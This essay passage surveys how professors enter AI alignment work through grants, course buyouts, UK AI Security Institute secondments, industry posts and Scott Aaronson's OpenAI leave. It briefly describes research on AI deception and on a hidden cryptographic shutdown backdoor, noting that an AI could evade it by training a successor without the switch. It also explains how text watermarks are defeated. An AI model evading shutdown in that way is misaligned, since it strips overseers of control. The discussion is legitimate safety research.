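In April 2025 Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving that November, recommended a grant of $94,600 to Johns Hopkins University. According to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, the grant would pay for course buyouts so that Anqi Liu, an assistant professor of computer science, could "explore and prepare for AI safety work", and for an AI safety retreat for Liu and her doctoral students. The description includes no requirement that she produce a paper or other result.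 Of the grants considered here, this one comes closest to paying a professor simply to find out whether the subject suits her.

The sum is exactly $86,000 plus 10%. In a call for proposals for new university courses, Open Philanthropy said its general policy was to pay universities no more than 10% of direct costs towards indirect costs. Liu's buyouts and retreat therefore most likely had a budget of $86,000, with another $8,600 going to the university for overheads, though this is an inference because the funder did not publish the budget. Some other awards to universities fit the same pattern. The grants to Percy Liang and to Jared Kaplan and Brice Ménard, described below, are $1,216,000 and $50,000 plus 10%. Among sums rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, only one in eleven would by chance equal a whole number of thousands plus 10%. Other grants from the same funder don't fit, so the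 pattern supports the inference but doesn't prove it.

The 10% limit on indirect costs leaves more of a small grant for the work it funds. If Johns Hopkins had added indirect costs at 50%, a rate chosen only for comparison, the same $94,600 would have left about $63,000 for Liu's time and the retreat.

Open Philanthropy did not give the number of courses either, but two or three is a fair guess. If benefits are 30% and none of the money goes to the retreat, $86,000 would cover almost three courses for the example professor at Iowa's price, or fewer than two at Oregon's price for natural scientists. As with the grant behind the Philosophy Fellowship, the record does not divide the total between the grant's purposes.

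#### What she has published since

Liu's earlier research was already close to alignment. Her entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, *Anqi Liu 0001*, lists papers going back to 2014 on how learning systems cope when new data differ from their training data. In *Anqi Liu*, her profile at the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology), she names this work and her research on measuring a model's uncertainty as relevant to the existential safety of AI.

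Two papers published since the award are clearly relevant to safety. One, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, introduces WATCH, a method for monitoring AI systems after deployment. The other, from the NeurIPS conference the same year, is about the trade-off between how factual and how specific a language model's statements are. Both continue Liu's work on uncertainty. WATCH was online by May 2025, so she and her co-authors must have done most of the work before the grant could have freed any time.

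ML Anthology's *Liu, Anqi* page lists eight papers from 2025 and early 2026, and none of their titles suggests a new line of research on AI alignment. One title contains the word "alignment", but there it means matching a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) during one kind of training. The others cover subjects such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and models of genetic sequences.

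It is too early to count this against the grant. A buyout awarded in April would probably not free any teaching time until the autumn at the earliest, and research begun in that time could take another year to appear. Even if Liu's research clearly changed direction, it would be hard to credit the buyout alone, because she also has support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder. Schmidt Sciences' *Anqi Liu* lists her in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. She is also an assistant professor in an area of computer science close to alignment, so her case is only indirect evidence about what eight free hours a week would do for a tenured chemist.

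### Trial grants

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, a smaller planning grant of $25,000. According to Good Ventures, the money was to let him spend significant time on Open Philanthropy's investigation into whether to give his group a much larger grant. Professors usually spend weeks applying for grants without pay, but here the funder covered that time whether or not it approved the larger grant.

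Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) records a grant of $1,337,600 over four years to support Liang and about three graduate students. He initially planned to choose among four topics, including how to defend machine-learning systems against deliberate attacks and how to build models that detect when their outputs are uncertain. Liang expected to spend about 20% of his research time on the work. If research were 40% of his job, a share that Wake Forest treats as typical, that would be 8% of his working year, slightly less than Wake Forest's figure for one course. A Stanford professor may well do more research than that, but most of the money must have paid for things other than Liang's time.

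Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising and chose to leave his agenda fairly open. It planned detailed discussions with him every six months. It wrote that the most likely reason not to renew the grant would be Liang deciding that alignment did not suit him or his students. An established professor might find it easier to accept a grant if the funder treats stopping as an ordinary outcome.

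Open Philanthropy also recommended $500,000 over four years to Princeton so that two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students, rather than Hazan himself, could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. That comes to $62,500 per student per year, including course development and teaching, which is less than the $86,000 that probably went to Liu's buyouts and retreat.

In March 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55,000 to Johns Hopkins for initial research by the physicist Jared Kaplan and the astrophysicist Brice Ménard on the principles behind neural network training and performance. Open Philanthropy had earlier asked Kaplan how it might encourage physicists to consider AI research, particularly on reducing AI's risks. They discussed the merits of approaching people early or late in their careers, and one idea was to offer research grants.

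Kaplan, one of the two recipients, later left academic life entirely and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. His departure shouldn't be credited to the small trial grant of $55,000, because he was interested enough to advise a funder on recruiting physicists before he received it, and he might have left anyway. Heads of department may still notice that he left after the grant, since buyouts appeal to universities partly because the professor stays.

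### Paying professors to build a course

Open Philanthropy also paid academics to develop courses on alignment and other subjects it funded. They could spend the money on summer salary, teaching buyouts, graduate assistants and up to $10,000 for guest speakers. Open Philanthropy expected to give roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to mid-career academics who wanted summer salary or a buyout. It asked for a one-page course outline and hoped, but did not require, that grantees would teach the course at least three times.

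Actual awards varied more widely. Open Philanthropy recommended $58,141 for Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course on alignment and other topics where computer science meets philosophy. Open Philanthropy's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment* (2023) lists $31,773 for Daniel Brown. The smallest award, in Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development* (2022), was $15,524. None of these descriptions shows how much was spent on teaching release, so the awards cannot be counted as known buyouts.

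A course grant gives the department a new course in return for the teaching it loses, and departments already know how to credit that work. Professors also have to read a literature properly before they can teach it. But preparing lectures uses up the freed hours, and writing a syllabus is only an indirect way to find out whether one can do original research in alignment.

Some of the same people also received research money. Open Philanthropy recommended $80,000 for Levinstein's research on alignment, and Brown received $140,000. Without the dates of both awards, it isn't clear whether teaching led to research or the funder backed people who were already doing both.

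### What funders offered in 2025 and 2026

Liu's grant is unusual because its stated purpose is a buyout. Recent awards to professors have mostly been ordinary research grants. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) announced $412,500 over two years for a team working on the safety and reliability of AI systems. That sum, too, is a round figure ($375,000) plus 10%.

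Ohio State University's *Event Recap* (2026) lists two safety awards to its faculty from Schmidt Sciences, one of $500,000 to three researchers and one of $92,364 to Sachin Kumar for work on the safety of language models in use. Kumar's award is almost the same size as Liu's grant, but it pays for a defined piece of research. Schmidt Sciences was also inviting proposals of $300,000 to $1 million for methods to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. A professor who has not yet read the literature would struggle to write such a proposal, so an exploratory buyout would come first.

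Some buyouts may be hidden inside research grants. Universities such as Syracuse and Wake Forest expect professors to put the cost of a released course in the budget of an outside grant, and public announcements seldom include that detail. There are therefore probably more buyouts than one would count from grant titles, although a buyout inside a research grant usually goes to someone who has already chosen the subject.

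Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists, as one example of a fundable applicant, a professor in a technical field who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore technical AI safety or AI governance. The application consists of a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, plus a half-page budget, and the funder aims to review it within six weeks. The funder profiles four past recipients, none of whom was a professor when they received the grant.

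Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, so it may turn down people who have enough support from elsewhere. A professor on a fully paid sabbatical would therefore have a weak case, while one on half pay could point to a definite gap in funding. Recipients must also report other income, and the funder may change the grant as a result. If a university will not release a professor for a whole year, a part-time project might fit Coefficient Giving's separate call for work that helps people enter the field. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to its science faculty, puts the average grant at around $300,000 and lists residencies and visitor programmes among the projects the funder will consider. That call seems better suited to someone who wants to host other professors than to someone who wants two afternoons a week free for research.

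Price probably isn't why buyouts are rare. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for junior grantmakers on the funder's technical team, puts the team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. A hundred buyouts the size of Liu's would cost $9.46 million, or about 6% of that. Whether they would be good value depends on how much it usually costs to change the direction of a scientist's research, which economists have estimated from much larger sets of grants.

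### Safe, but solitary

A buyout carries little risk for the professor, who keeps the same post, salary and students and doesn't have to move a family or close a laboratory. At Syracuse, a buyout does not affect eligibility for research leave, so a professor can try alignment for a semester and still use the sabbatical for it if the trial goes well. If the trial goes badly, the professor loses perhaps one paper in the home field.

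The arrangement also leaves the professor among the same colleagues, none of whom may work on alignment. A newcomer reading alone can easily spend the 120 hours on a problem that people in the field gave up on two years earlier. The professor also still has deadlines in the home field, and nobody else protects the freed hours from them. Liu's retreat was a sensible partial answer, because if her students learned the subject with her, she could discuss it with them every week, though they would all be beginners.

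A larger grant from another field shows how a buyout can let a researcher work with experienced colleagues. Open Philanthropy's *Dartmouth — Course Buyouts* (2024) records $349,000 over two years for the economist Christopher Snyder to lead research at the University of Chicago's Market Shaping Accelerator, which studies how funders can reward useful inventions. Dartmouth says Snyder leads the Accelerator with Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate and longtime collaborator. At $174,500 a year, the grant would cover about three-quarters of the example professor's salary and benefits, far more than the cost of buying out one or two courses.

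The Sloan Foundation's *Dartmouth College* (2025) records a further $966,417 for research led by Snyder in collaboration with Kremer and the Accelerator. Snyder probably owed much of that success to already knowing the subject and the people, so his case is weak evidence about professors who change fields. But he did not have to give up his post at Dartmouth to work with a team based elsewhere. An alignment funder could offer a newcomer something similar on a smaller scale by buying out one course so the professor can work on an existing project, with a weekly meeting they can join from home.

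## Government secondments and part-time posts, judged by their job terms

A secondment or part-time post places a professor in an organisation that already works on alignment, whereas a professor who buys out a course may still have no colleagues in the field. The main example here is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government that tests advanced AI systems and studies how to make them safer. Job advertisements are good evidence of pay, hours and entry requirements, but not of who took the posts, what those people agreed with their universities or how many went back.

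### How a secondment works

In an ordinary secondment, the borrowing organisation reimburses the university for the professor's salary, and the professor resumes the university post at the end. Alternatively, the institute can employ the professor directly during unpaid leave. The professor then receives the institute's salary and pension, but can return to the university only if the leave covers the whole contract.

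In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, advertised for research scientists on loans or secondments of 12 to 24 months. It offered part-time work but wanted at least four days a week, which would leave a professor at most one day for doctoral students and other university work. The 12-month minimum equals the usual maximum for unpaid leave at UT Austin and in Oxford's social sciences division, so a professor on such leave would have no time to spare if the start date slipped.

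Civil servants had to get their department's agreement before applying, and the secondment terms covered the grade they would return to. The Institute published no equivalent rule for professors. They would be wise to ask their university for a similar written agreement covering teaching load as well as rank.

The Institute also did not state who would own the results. A seconded professor is employed by one organisation and directed by another, so both could claim the same code or paper unless the secondment agreement settles ownership first. The agreement should also cover confidential material. Institute staff can use some AI models before their release, and a professor presumably could not take unpublished findings about those models back to a university laboratory.

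The 2024 post was fairly open to experts in other relevant subjects, such as chemistry or biology, and the Institute expected few applicants to know both their subject and machine learning. However, it looked for strong Python programming and set a coding test to complete within 72 hours. This could be difficult for a senior professor who has left all the coding to students for the past decade.

AISI's *Research Director* (2025) advertised a more senior role, open to heads of academic laboratories. It required at least 12 months' service and three days a week in the London office, and AISI said it might be able to support secondments. Because the job was hybrid, a professor could not assume that the other two days were free for university work. Candidates typically needed at least five years of modern machine-learning research, which made the role unsuitable for most people trying alignment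 for the first time.

### What the Institute pays

The 2024 advertisement listed a salary of £85,000 to £135,000, but new entrants were expected to start at the bottom of their pay band. A year later, the Institute said that senior technical staff usually earned £105,000 to £145,000 and that it would consider paying a research director more.

These totals combine a base salary with a "technical talent allowance". According to AISI's *Careers*, both are paid together and staff can spend the allowance as they like. But the Institute makes pension contributions only on the base salary, at 28.97%. The table uses the pay scale in AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026. The last column shows the pension contribution for each base salary.

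| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | About £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | About £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | About £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | About £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | About £21,600 |

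At Level 7, the pension contribution is about 15% of total pay, roughly half the advertised rate. Total pay at the bottom of Level 4 and the top of Level 6 is the same as in 2024, but more of it now counts towards a pension.

At Level 4, AISI pays an allowance that nearly doubles the base salary. The base salary alone is close to the £45,505 to £51,465 that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a two-year research post in 2026.

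Professors earn more than that, and their pay varies. A professor earning £90,000, a round figure assumed here, would get a raise of between £15,000 and £55,000 in the senior technical range. If the university contributed 15% of salary to a pension, or £13,500, the Institute's contribution would also be higher than the university's. But these gains apply to direct employment. The Institute warns that benefits may differ on secondment, and a professor who stays on the university payroll might still earn £90,000.

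An American would do less well, because the Institute's top rate of £145,000 is $188,500 for twelve months' work, at an assumed $1.30 to the pound, while the example professor earns $180,000 for nine. The Institute's rate comes to about $15,700 a month, slightly more than Livermore pays its visitors.

### Vetting and years of residence

The Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is the greater obstacle for visitors from abroad. Everyone hired for the Misuse Red Team must pass a criminal record check and the government's baseline personnel check, and the Institute strongly prefers people who are also eligible for a Counter Terrorism Check. The Counter Terrorism Check and the higher Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, a higher level still, usually requires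 ten.

An American who came to London for a one-year sabbatical would therefore go home before becoming eligible for even the Counter Terrorism Check. A foreign professor who had worked at Oxford for six years would normally meet the residence requirement for the first two levels but not for Developed Vetting. Requirements vary by role and some roles need no vetting, so a visitor from abroad would still have some posts to choose from, but fewer.

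The restrictions are tightest in some of the work where outside scientists would be most useful. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* reproduces an advertisement for AISI's chemical and biological team. The advertisement required eligibility for Developed Vetting and described it as "largely restricted to UK nationals". A chemist in Boston with twenty years' experience of toxic compounds could not normally take that job. The 2024 advertisement suggested that secondment might be a way round the nationality rules, but secondment would not shorten the years of residence needed for vetting.

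### Professors who led research at the Institute

Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, is the best example of someone who came from another field. Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) announced his appointment that January. The Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts. This work is more AI safety than alignment.

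Summerfield kept his Oxford post, at least at first. His university profile, *Christopher Summerfield*, lists his professorship, college fellowship and Institute role together. He also describes a research group at Oxford and holds a Discovery Award from the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds research. The profile uses the Institute's old name, so it is weaker evidence of his position in 2026. AISI's *About* still named him as Research Director in June 2026, more than two years after he joined. A single year of leave could not have covered that period, so he most likely had a long secondment or divided his week between the two jobs, but neither employer explains the arrangement in these announcements.

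He also already had experience with AI. His Oxford group uses neural networks as theories of how people learn, and in 2022 he published a book on how knowledge of the brain can help build AI. His appointment shows that a neuroscientist could lead research at the Institute, but not whether one who had never worked with AI could.

Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher, came before him. Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* describes Gal as a tutorial fellow at the Oxford college when he became the first research director of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which developed into the Institute. AISI now lists him as a former research director. The University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal* still listed him as an associate professor and head of a research group in September 2026, so he either kept his Oxford post throughout or returned to it.

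His university research also overlaps with the Institute's. Christ Church's *OPEN-SOURCE AI SAFETY* (2025) names Gal as senior author of a study by researchers at Oxford, AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They filtered potentially harmful knowledge out of a language model's training data, which made it harder to teach the finished model that knowledge later. Joint papers of this kind also count at the university, which is reassuring for a professor worried about returning there.

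Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's former chief scientist, came from the AI company Google DeepMind and had no professorship to resume. In *Reflections on AISI*, he cites family reasons for leaving and says he plans to start an alignment research non-profit near San Francisco. He could move straight into a new alignment post, whereas a professor on secondment would normally have to return to teaching first.

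### A professor with a second job at Anthropic

Roger Grosse has combined a university post with a company job for at least two years. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* lists him in 2024 as an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of technical staff at Anthropic. His university page still listed both roles in August 2026. At Anthropic, he works on training data attribution, finding the training examples that led a model to behave in a particular way.

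He previously researched how neural networks learn during training, and he now applies that research to alignment. Because he was already working in machine learning, he had less to learn than a physicist or an economist would.

The University of Toronto knew about Grosse's job at Anthropic when it promoted him to a prominent role. Its *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* announced five-year chairs for Grosse and his colleague David Duvenaud, who was also working at Anthropic. Another university announcement describes the company work as additional to their academic roles. CIFAR's *Roger Grosse* records that the Canadian research organisation also renewed his AI chair in 2023. The University of Toronto's *Graduate Students* page listed him in August 2025 as accepting new graduate students but not postdoctoral researchers.

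Grosse does not say on his university page how he divides his time. UT Austin's limit for full-time staff would allow about a day a week, but Toronto has its own rules and may have agreed to different terms with him. His career shows that a professor can hold both jobs, but too little of his contract is public for another professor to copy it.

It is similarly unclear how conflicts of interest are handled. Grosse discloses both employers, which lets readers of his papers judge. But the Schwartz Reisman Institute expects its chairs to share findings with the world, and its director includes policymakers among the people universities should inform. A chair holder could be explaining AI risks to a government that is deciding how to regulate the company paying part of his income. The company may also want to withhold a result that a student needs for a thesis. Professors negotiating such posts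 should ask who decides in these cases and whether the university expects them to stand aside.

#### What the AI2050 fellowship supports

Grosse also has a Senior Fellowship from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme. According to the AI2050 site, Grosse's research project addresses two problems that developers face when they try to show that an AI system is safe. The first is to work out which properties of a model have changed after a stage of training. The second is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or to calculate an upper limit on how likely they are.

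The Schmidt Sciences site lists only Toronto as Grosse's affiliation, although the biography beside it mentions Anthropic, so the fellowship seems to support his university research. The site does not give the amount or specify whether the money pays for students, computing or his own time. His fellowship project and his company work both concern how training produces particular behaviour. This overlap probably makes his divided week more productive, but it also makes it harder to tell which employer paid for an idea.

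### Joint projects without leave

A professor can work with the Institute without taking leave. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes joint projects that usually last four to six months and range from hands-on research to expert advice. Applicants send a CV, a list of relevant publications and a 500-word research statement, then refine the topic with Institute staff. Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with the Institute on reducing deception by AI models, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University worked on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model after training.

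Ownership is simpler than in a secondment because the Institute intends to publish the results as joint papers, open-source code or datasets. It decides case by case whether to provide money or computing. A professor would usually have to take the time from an existing research allowance or a course buyout.

A joint project of four to six months, at one day a week, takes 17 to 26 working days. A year at the Institute, at four days a week, comes to about 180 after holidays. A joint project can therefore answer one well-chosen question, and a newcomer would learn much less from it than from a year at the Institute. But it is easy to stop, and it lets the professor and the Institute find out whether they work well together before negotiating a secondment.

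The Institute also funds research elsewhere. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* reports seed grants of up to £200,000 for 20 independent projects on protecting the infrastructure and social systems that use AI. Most of this work is outside alignment, but a power-grid specialist, for instance, could contribute without changing fields first.

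### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Such a place could suit a professor on leave, who would see how a company trains and checks its models without joining its staff. But by mid-November, all the announced places had gone to organisations rather than individual academics.

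Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, a company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as the first partner. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* puts the METR team at six employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

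The closest academic link is at Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is also an associate professor of statistics at Berkeley, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. Transluce has not named the staff it will send to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether he will be among them. Academics could also be working for the other evaluators, but the companies have not offered places that professors can apply for directly.

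A professor could try to join one of the evaluators temporarily. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December, partly during the university vacation, with no payment from OpenAI. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at the company, about a semester.

The conditions would be restrictive for an academic. OpenAI must approve each Transluce evaluator and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that remain internal. A professor who needs a paper from the semester might have very little to publish.

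Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports on talks about barring evaluators at one AI company from working at another at the same time. Someone with a job like Grosse's would be unlikely to qualify under such rules, so a professor may have to choose between working for these companies and evaluating them.

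### Whether divided time produces enough

Two part-time jobs usually leave less time for research than one full-time job. Suppose meetings, email and administration take one day a week at each employer. A person with two jobs then has three days a week left for research instead of four, a loss of a quarter, not counting the effort of switching between projects.

Newcomers lose more because they have to learn the field first. If they split the three remaining days equally, they have a day and a half, or about 12 hours a week, for alignment. At that pace, the 520 hours of study assumed for a newcomer would take 43 weeks.

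A professor who takes a part-time post keeps a research group. Grosse can recruit doctoral students and apply for grants that a company employee could not easily hold, and his students can work on alignment while he is at Anthropic. He has argued that academics are well placed to do fundamental research that many organisations can use but no single company urgently needs. If two or three students take up such research, their work could easily outweigh the day a week their supervisor loses to a second set of meetings.

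Independence is a weaker argument for a company affiliation. A tenured professor can resign from the company and still have a salary, which makes it easier to object to what the company does. But a professor who values the second income or the access to unreleased models has a reason to soften any objections. A government secondment largely avoids this financial conflict, although the professor must still respect confidentiality and work on the government's priorities.

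Dividing time therefore makes the most sense for people like Grosse and Summerfield, who already had research groups working with neural networks. A professor without a background in neural networks or students who work with them would probably do better to spend a year on alignment full-time and consider a part-time affiliation afterwards.

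## Case reports of professors on leave at AI companies

Scott Aaronson took leave to spend two years at OpenAI, and David Duvenaud took leave to spend about seventeen months at Anthropic. Both then returned to their universities. Their blog posts and interviews about these stays are good evidence of how such a leave comes about and what it can produce. They cannot show how often it works, because both men were well known before they left and are describing their own experience, and professors whose leave was unproductive have little reason to write about it.

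### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist who has spent most of his career studying the capabilities and limits of quantum computers. Stony Brook University's lecture announcement *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment* says he holds a chair at UT Austin and is founding director of its Quantum Information Center. He uses tools from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require.

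Aaronson's leave began with an exchange on his blog. Readers asked what it would take to get him working on alignment, and he replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that looked answerable and on which he had an unusual angle. He said that money was not the main issue, and that he had a terrible record with subjects he took up only because he felt he should. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was. He announced the move in *OpenAI!* in June 2022, a week before he started.

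He had known since about 2005 that some people considered advanced AI a grave danger, but had stayed out of the field because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do about it. During the leave he told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, so that something outside the researcher can show when an idea is wrong. Alignment had long had neither, but GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's text and image generators, gave people real systems on which to test their ideas.

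The other influence on Aaronson was Paul Christiano, a former student who had left quantum computing for AI safety and taken ideas from complexity theory with him. As a result, Aaronson met alignment researchers who were already more enthusiastic than he was about the relevance of his theorems.

Aaronson wondered at first why OpenAI wanted a quantum computing theorist. He had studied AI for only a year or two as a graduate student, around 2000, but he didn't intend to retrain as an engineer. When a reader of his blog suggested that he might be too old for AI, Aaronson, then 41, answered that he would be doing the same kind of theory as before in a new domain. He therefore needed much less preparation than a professor who has to take the AI Security Institute's 72-hour coding test.

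Aaronson's original arrangement was for one year. For family reasons, he worked mostly from home in Texas and travelled occasionally to San Francisco. He kept 30% of his time, or a day and a half a week, for the Quantum Information Center and his students and postdocs. He signed a non-disclosure agreement but expected to keep blogging his general thoughts about AI safety. Since 2025, UT Austin has had an external appointment that would let a professor formalise such a split by keeping 30% of the post.

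Aaronson's courses suffered more than his research group. A reader who had hoped to take his class on quantum information asked whether it would still run. Aaronson apologised, wrote that the students counting on it had made him hesitate more than anything else, and suggested waiting until 2023–24. The leave then grew to two years, so students who followed that advice may not have been able to take the class that year either.

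#### What complexity theory could offer

Most progress in alignment has come from trying things and keeping what works. When Aaronson joined OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, one of its leaders, and others argued to him that this is not good enough for safety. A method that has passed every test so far could still fail on a much more capable system, so it matters what one can prove.

OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge questions too hard to settle alone. Complexity theorists had already studied a similar situation, the interactive proof, in which a weak but honest verifier questions an immensely powerful prover who may be lying. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so a prover who makes a false claim will almost certainly eventually give an answer that the verifier can recognise as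 wrong. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a verifier can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long.

The theorem applies only to claims already stated in mathematical form. Nobody knows how to state "this AI will do what I want" that way, and Aaronson suspects that finding a way to do so is most of the problem.

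Aaronson also thought about how a system could learn in an environment where one wrong move is fatal, and how hard it is to compute an explanation of a neural network's output. Another of his ideas was a hidden off switch. Cryptographers had described a way to plant a backdoor, a secret input that triggers unusual behaviour, in certain simple neural networks. Finding the backdoor would require solving a problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The cryptographers were thinking of sabotage, but Aaronson pointed out that developers could use the same method to install a shutdown command that even the AI could not locate.

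This idea now looks less secure because other researchers have found technical problems in the cryptographers' paper. Aaronson also recognised from the start that an AI could work around the command even if it were hidden, for example by training a successor that lacks it.

#### How the watermark works

Aaronson's best-known result from OpenAI is a way to watermark text with a hidden statistical signal that identifies the model that generated the text. He devised it in the autumn of 2022, soon after he arrived, and explained it in detail to Filan.

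A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities the same and changes only how the software picks.

For each candidate token, the software computes a number *r* between 0 and 1 from a secret key and the run of five tokens that would end in that candidate. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same five tokens always give the same number. The software then picks the candidate with the largest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the candidate's probability.

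Suppose the model gives "road" a probability of 0.9 and "lane" 0.1. If *r* is 0.5 for "road" and 0.9 for "lane", the values are about 0.46 and 0.35, and the software writes "road". It would write "lane" only if that word's *r* were unusually high. An *r* of 0.95, for example, would raise the value for "lane" to about 0.60. Over many such choices, "lane" comes up one time in ten, matching the model's probability, so the quality of the writing does not suffer.

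To test a text, someone with the key recomputes *r* for every run of five tokens and adds up log(1/(1 − *r*)). They do not need the prompt or the model's probabilities. In ordinary text, each run adds 1 on average, using natural logarithms. In watermarked text, high values of *r* occur more often, so the total is larger. If every token were an even choice between two candidates, each run would add 1.5 on average, and 200 runs would total about 300 instead of 200. The total for ordinary text of that length usually varies by only about 14 by chance.

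Real text often leaves little choice about the next token. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed to detect the watermark grows in proportion to (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how open each choice is, and α is the acceptable error rate. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required, while cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles it. The scheme cannot mark a list of prime numbers, because it has almost no entropy.

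Changing one token disturbs only the five runs that contain it, so light editing leaves most of the signal in place. But a student can defeat the scheme by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program, or by having another model paraphrase it. If the company publishes the key, anyone can check a text, but anyone can also adjust a text until the check fails, or forge a watermark on something the model never wrote.

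Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that seemed to work very well. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers to a competitor. Google DeepMind put a very similar scheme, called SynthID, into its Gemini models, but users had to apply for access to the detector, and few had received it by late 2025.

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have objected that they worry about a superintelligence wiping out humanity, not undergraduates cheating on essays. He replies that the watermark raises the general question of whether an AI can be marked so that its outputs always remain recognisable. That is a good research question, and other theorists have since taken it well beyond his work. But a watermark identifies where a text came from without making the model behave better, so the result is more about protecting against misuse than about alignment.

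#### The end of the team and the return to Texas

By May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had recruited Aaronson, had both resigned from OpenAI. Sutskever's departure followed a conflict on its board six months earlier. Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's came as a shock. OpenAI split up the Superalignment team, which the two had led and Aaronson belonged to, and moved its members into other teams. Aaronson's leave was already due to end that summer, and he planned to spend the remaining months helping to get the watermark released.

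In 2022 Aaronson expected to go back to quantum computing full-time. Two years later he planned to move at least some of his research to problems shared by theoretical computer science and AI safety, recruit students to work on them and apply for grants. He has since done all three. Good Ventures records a grant of $1,650,000 over three years to UT Austin for his research on AI safety and complexity theory. The sum is $1.5 million plus 10%, the same pattern as in Anqi Liu's much smaller grant.

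Aaronson announced the award in spring 2025 in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, when two doctoral students and several undergraduates were already working with him in this direction. He had also applied for several quantum computing grants, but feared that cuts at the US National Science Foundation would affect them. Working in alignment as well gave him some protection against funding problems in quantum computing.

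One of the group's problems concerns interpretability. Christiano conjectures that whenever a neural network has a striking property that a random network would almost never have, such as producing at least one positive output for every possible input, there is a short piece of evidence that distinguishes it from a random network. If he is right, researchers have more reason to hope that they can find an explanation for a network's unusual behaviour. Aaronson is sceptical, because the property could hold for some inscrutable reason.

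Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have worked out which networks the conjecture makes sense for, but have not settled it. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input. With some functions, a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, which usually makes the two kinds of network impossible to tell apart. For networks that are extremely wide compared with their depth, Aaronson and Dunbar proved that outputs for different inputs become unrelated exactly when the function's average over a standard bell curve is zero. This precise result on a preliminary question is a fair example of what a theorist can produce in the first few years.

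In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in late 2025, Aaronson admits that he still has no "systematic answer" to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of problems where theory has helped or might help. He wrote in 2024 that mostly avoiding the subject for 15 years now seemed a huge mistake. By then he also expected that his main identity would always be that of an academic.

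The research group is probably worth more to the field than anything he finished at OpenAI. If he had resigned from UT Austin in 2022, he could not have offered doctoral places in theory and alignment three years later. His two years at the company also gave him time to find out which problems suited him before a funder paid for a group, as Liu's buyout was meant to do.

### David Duvenaud at Anthropic

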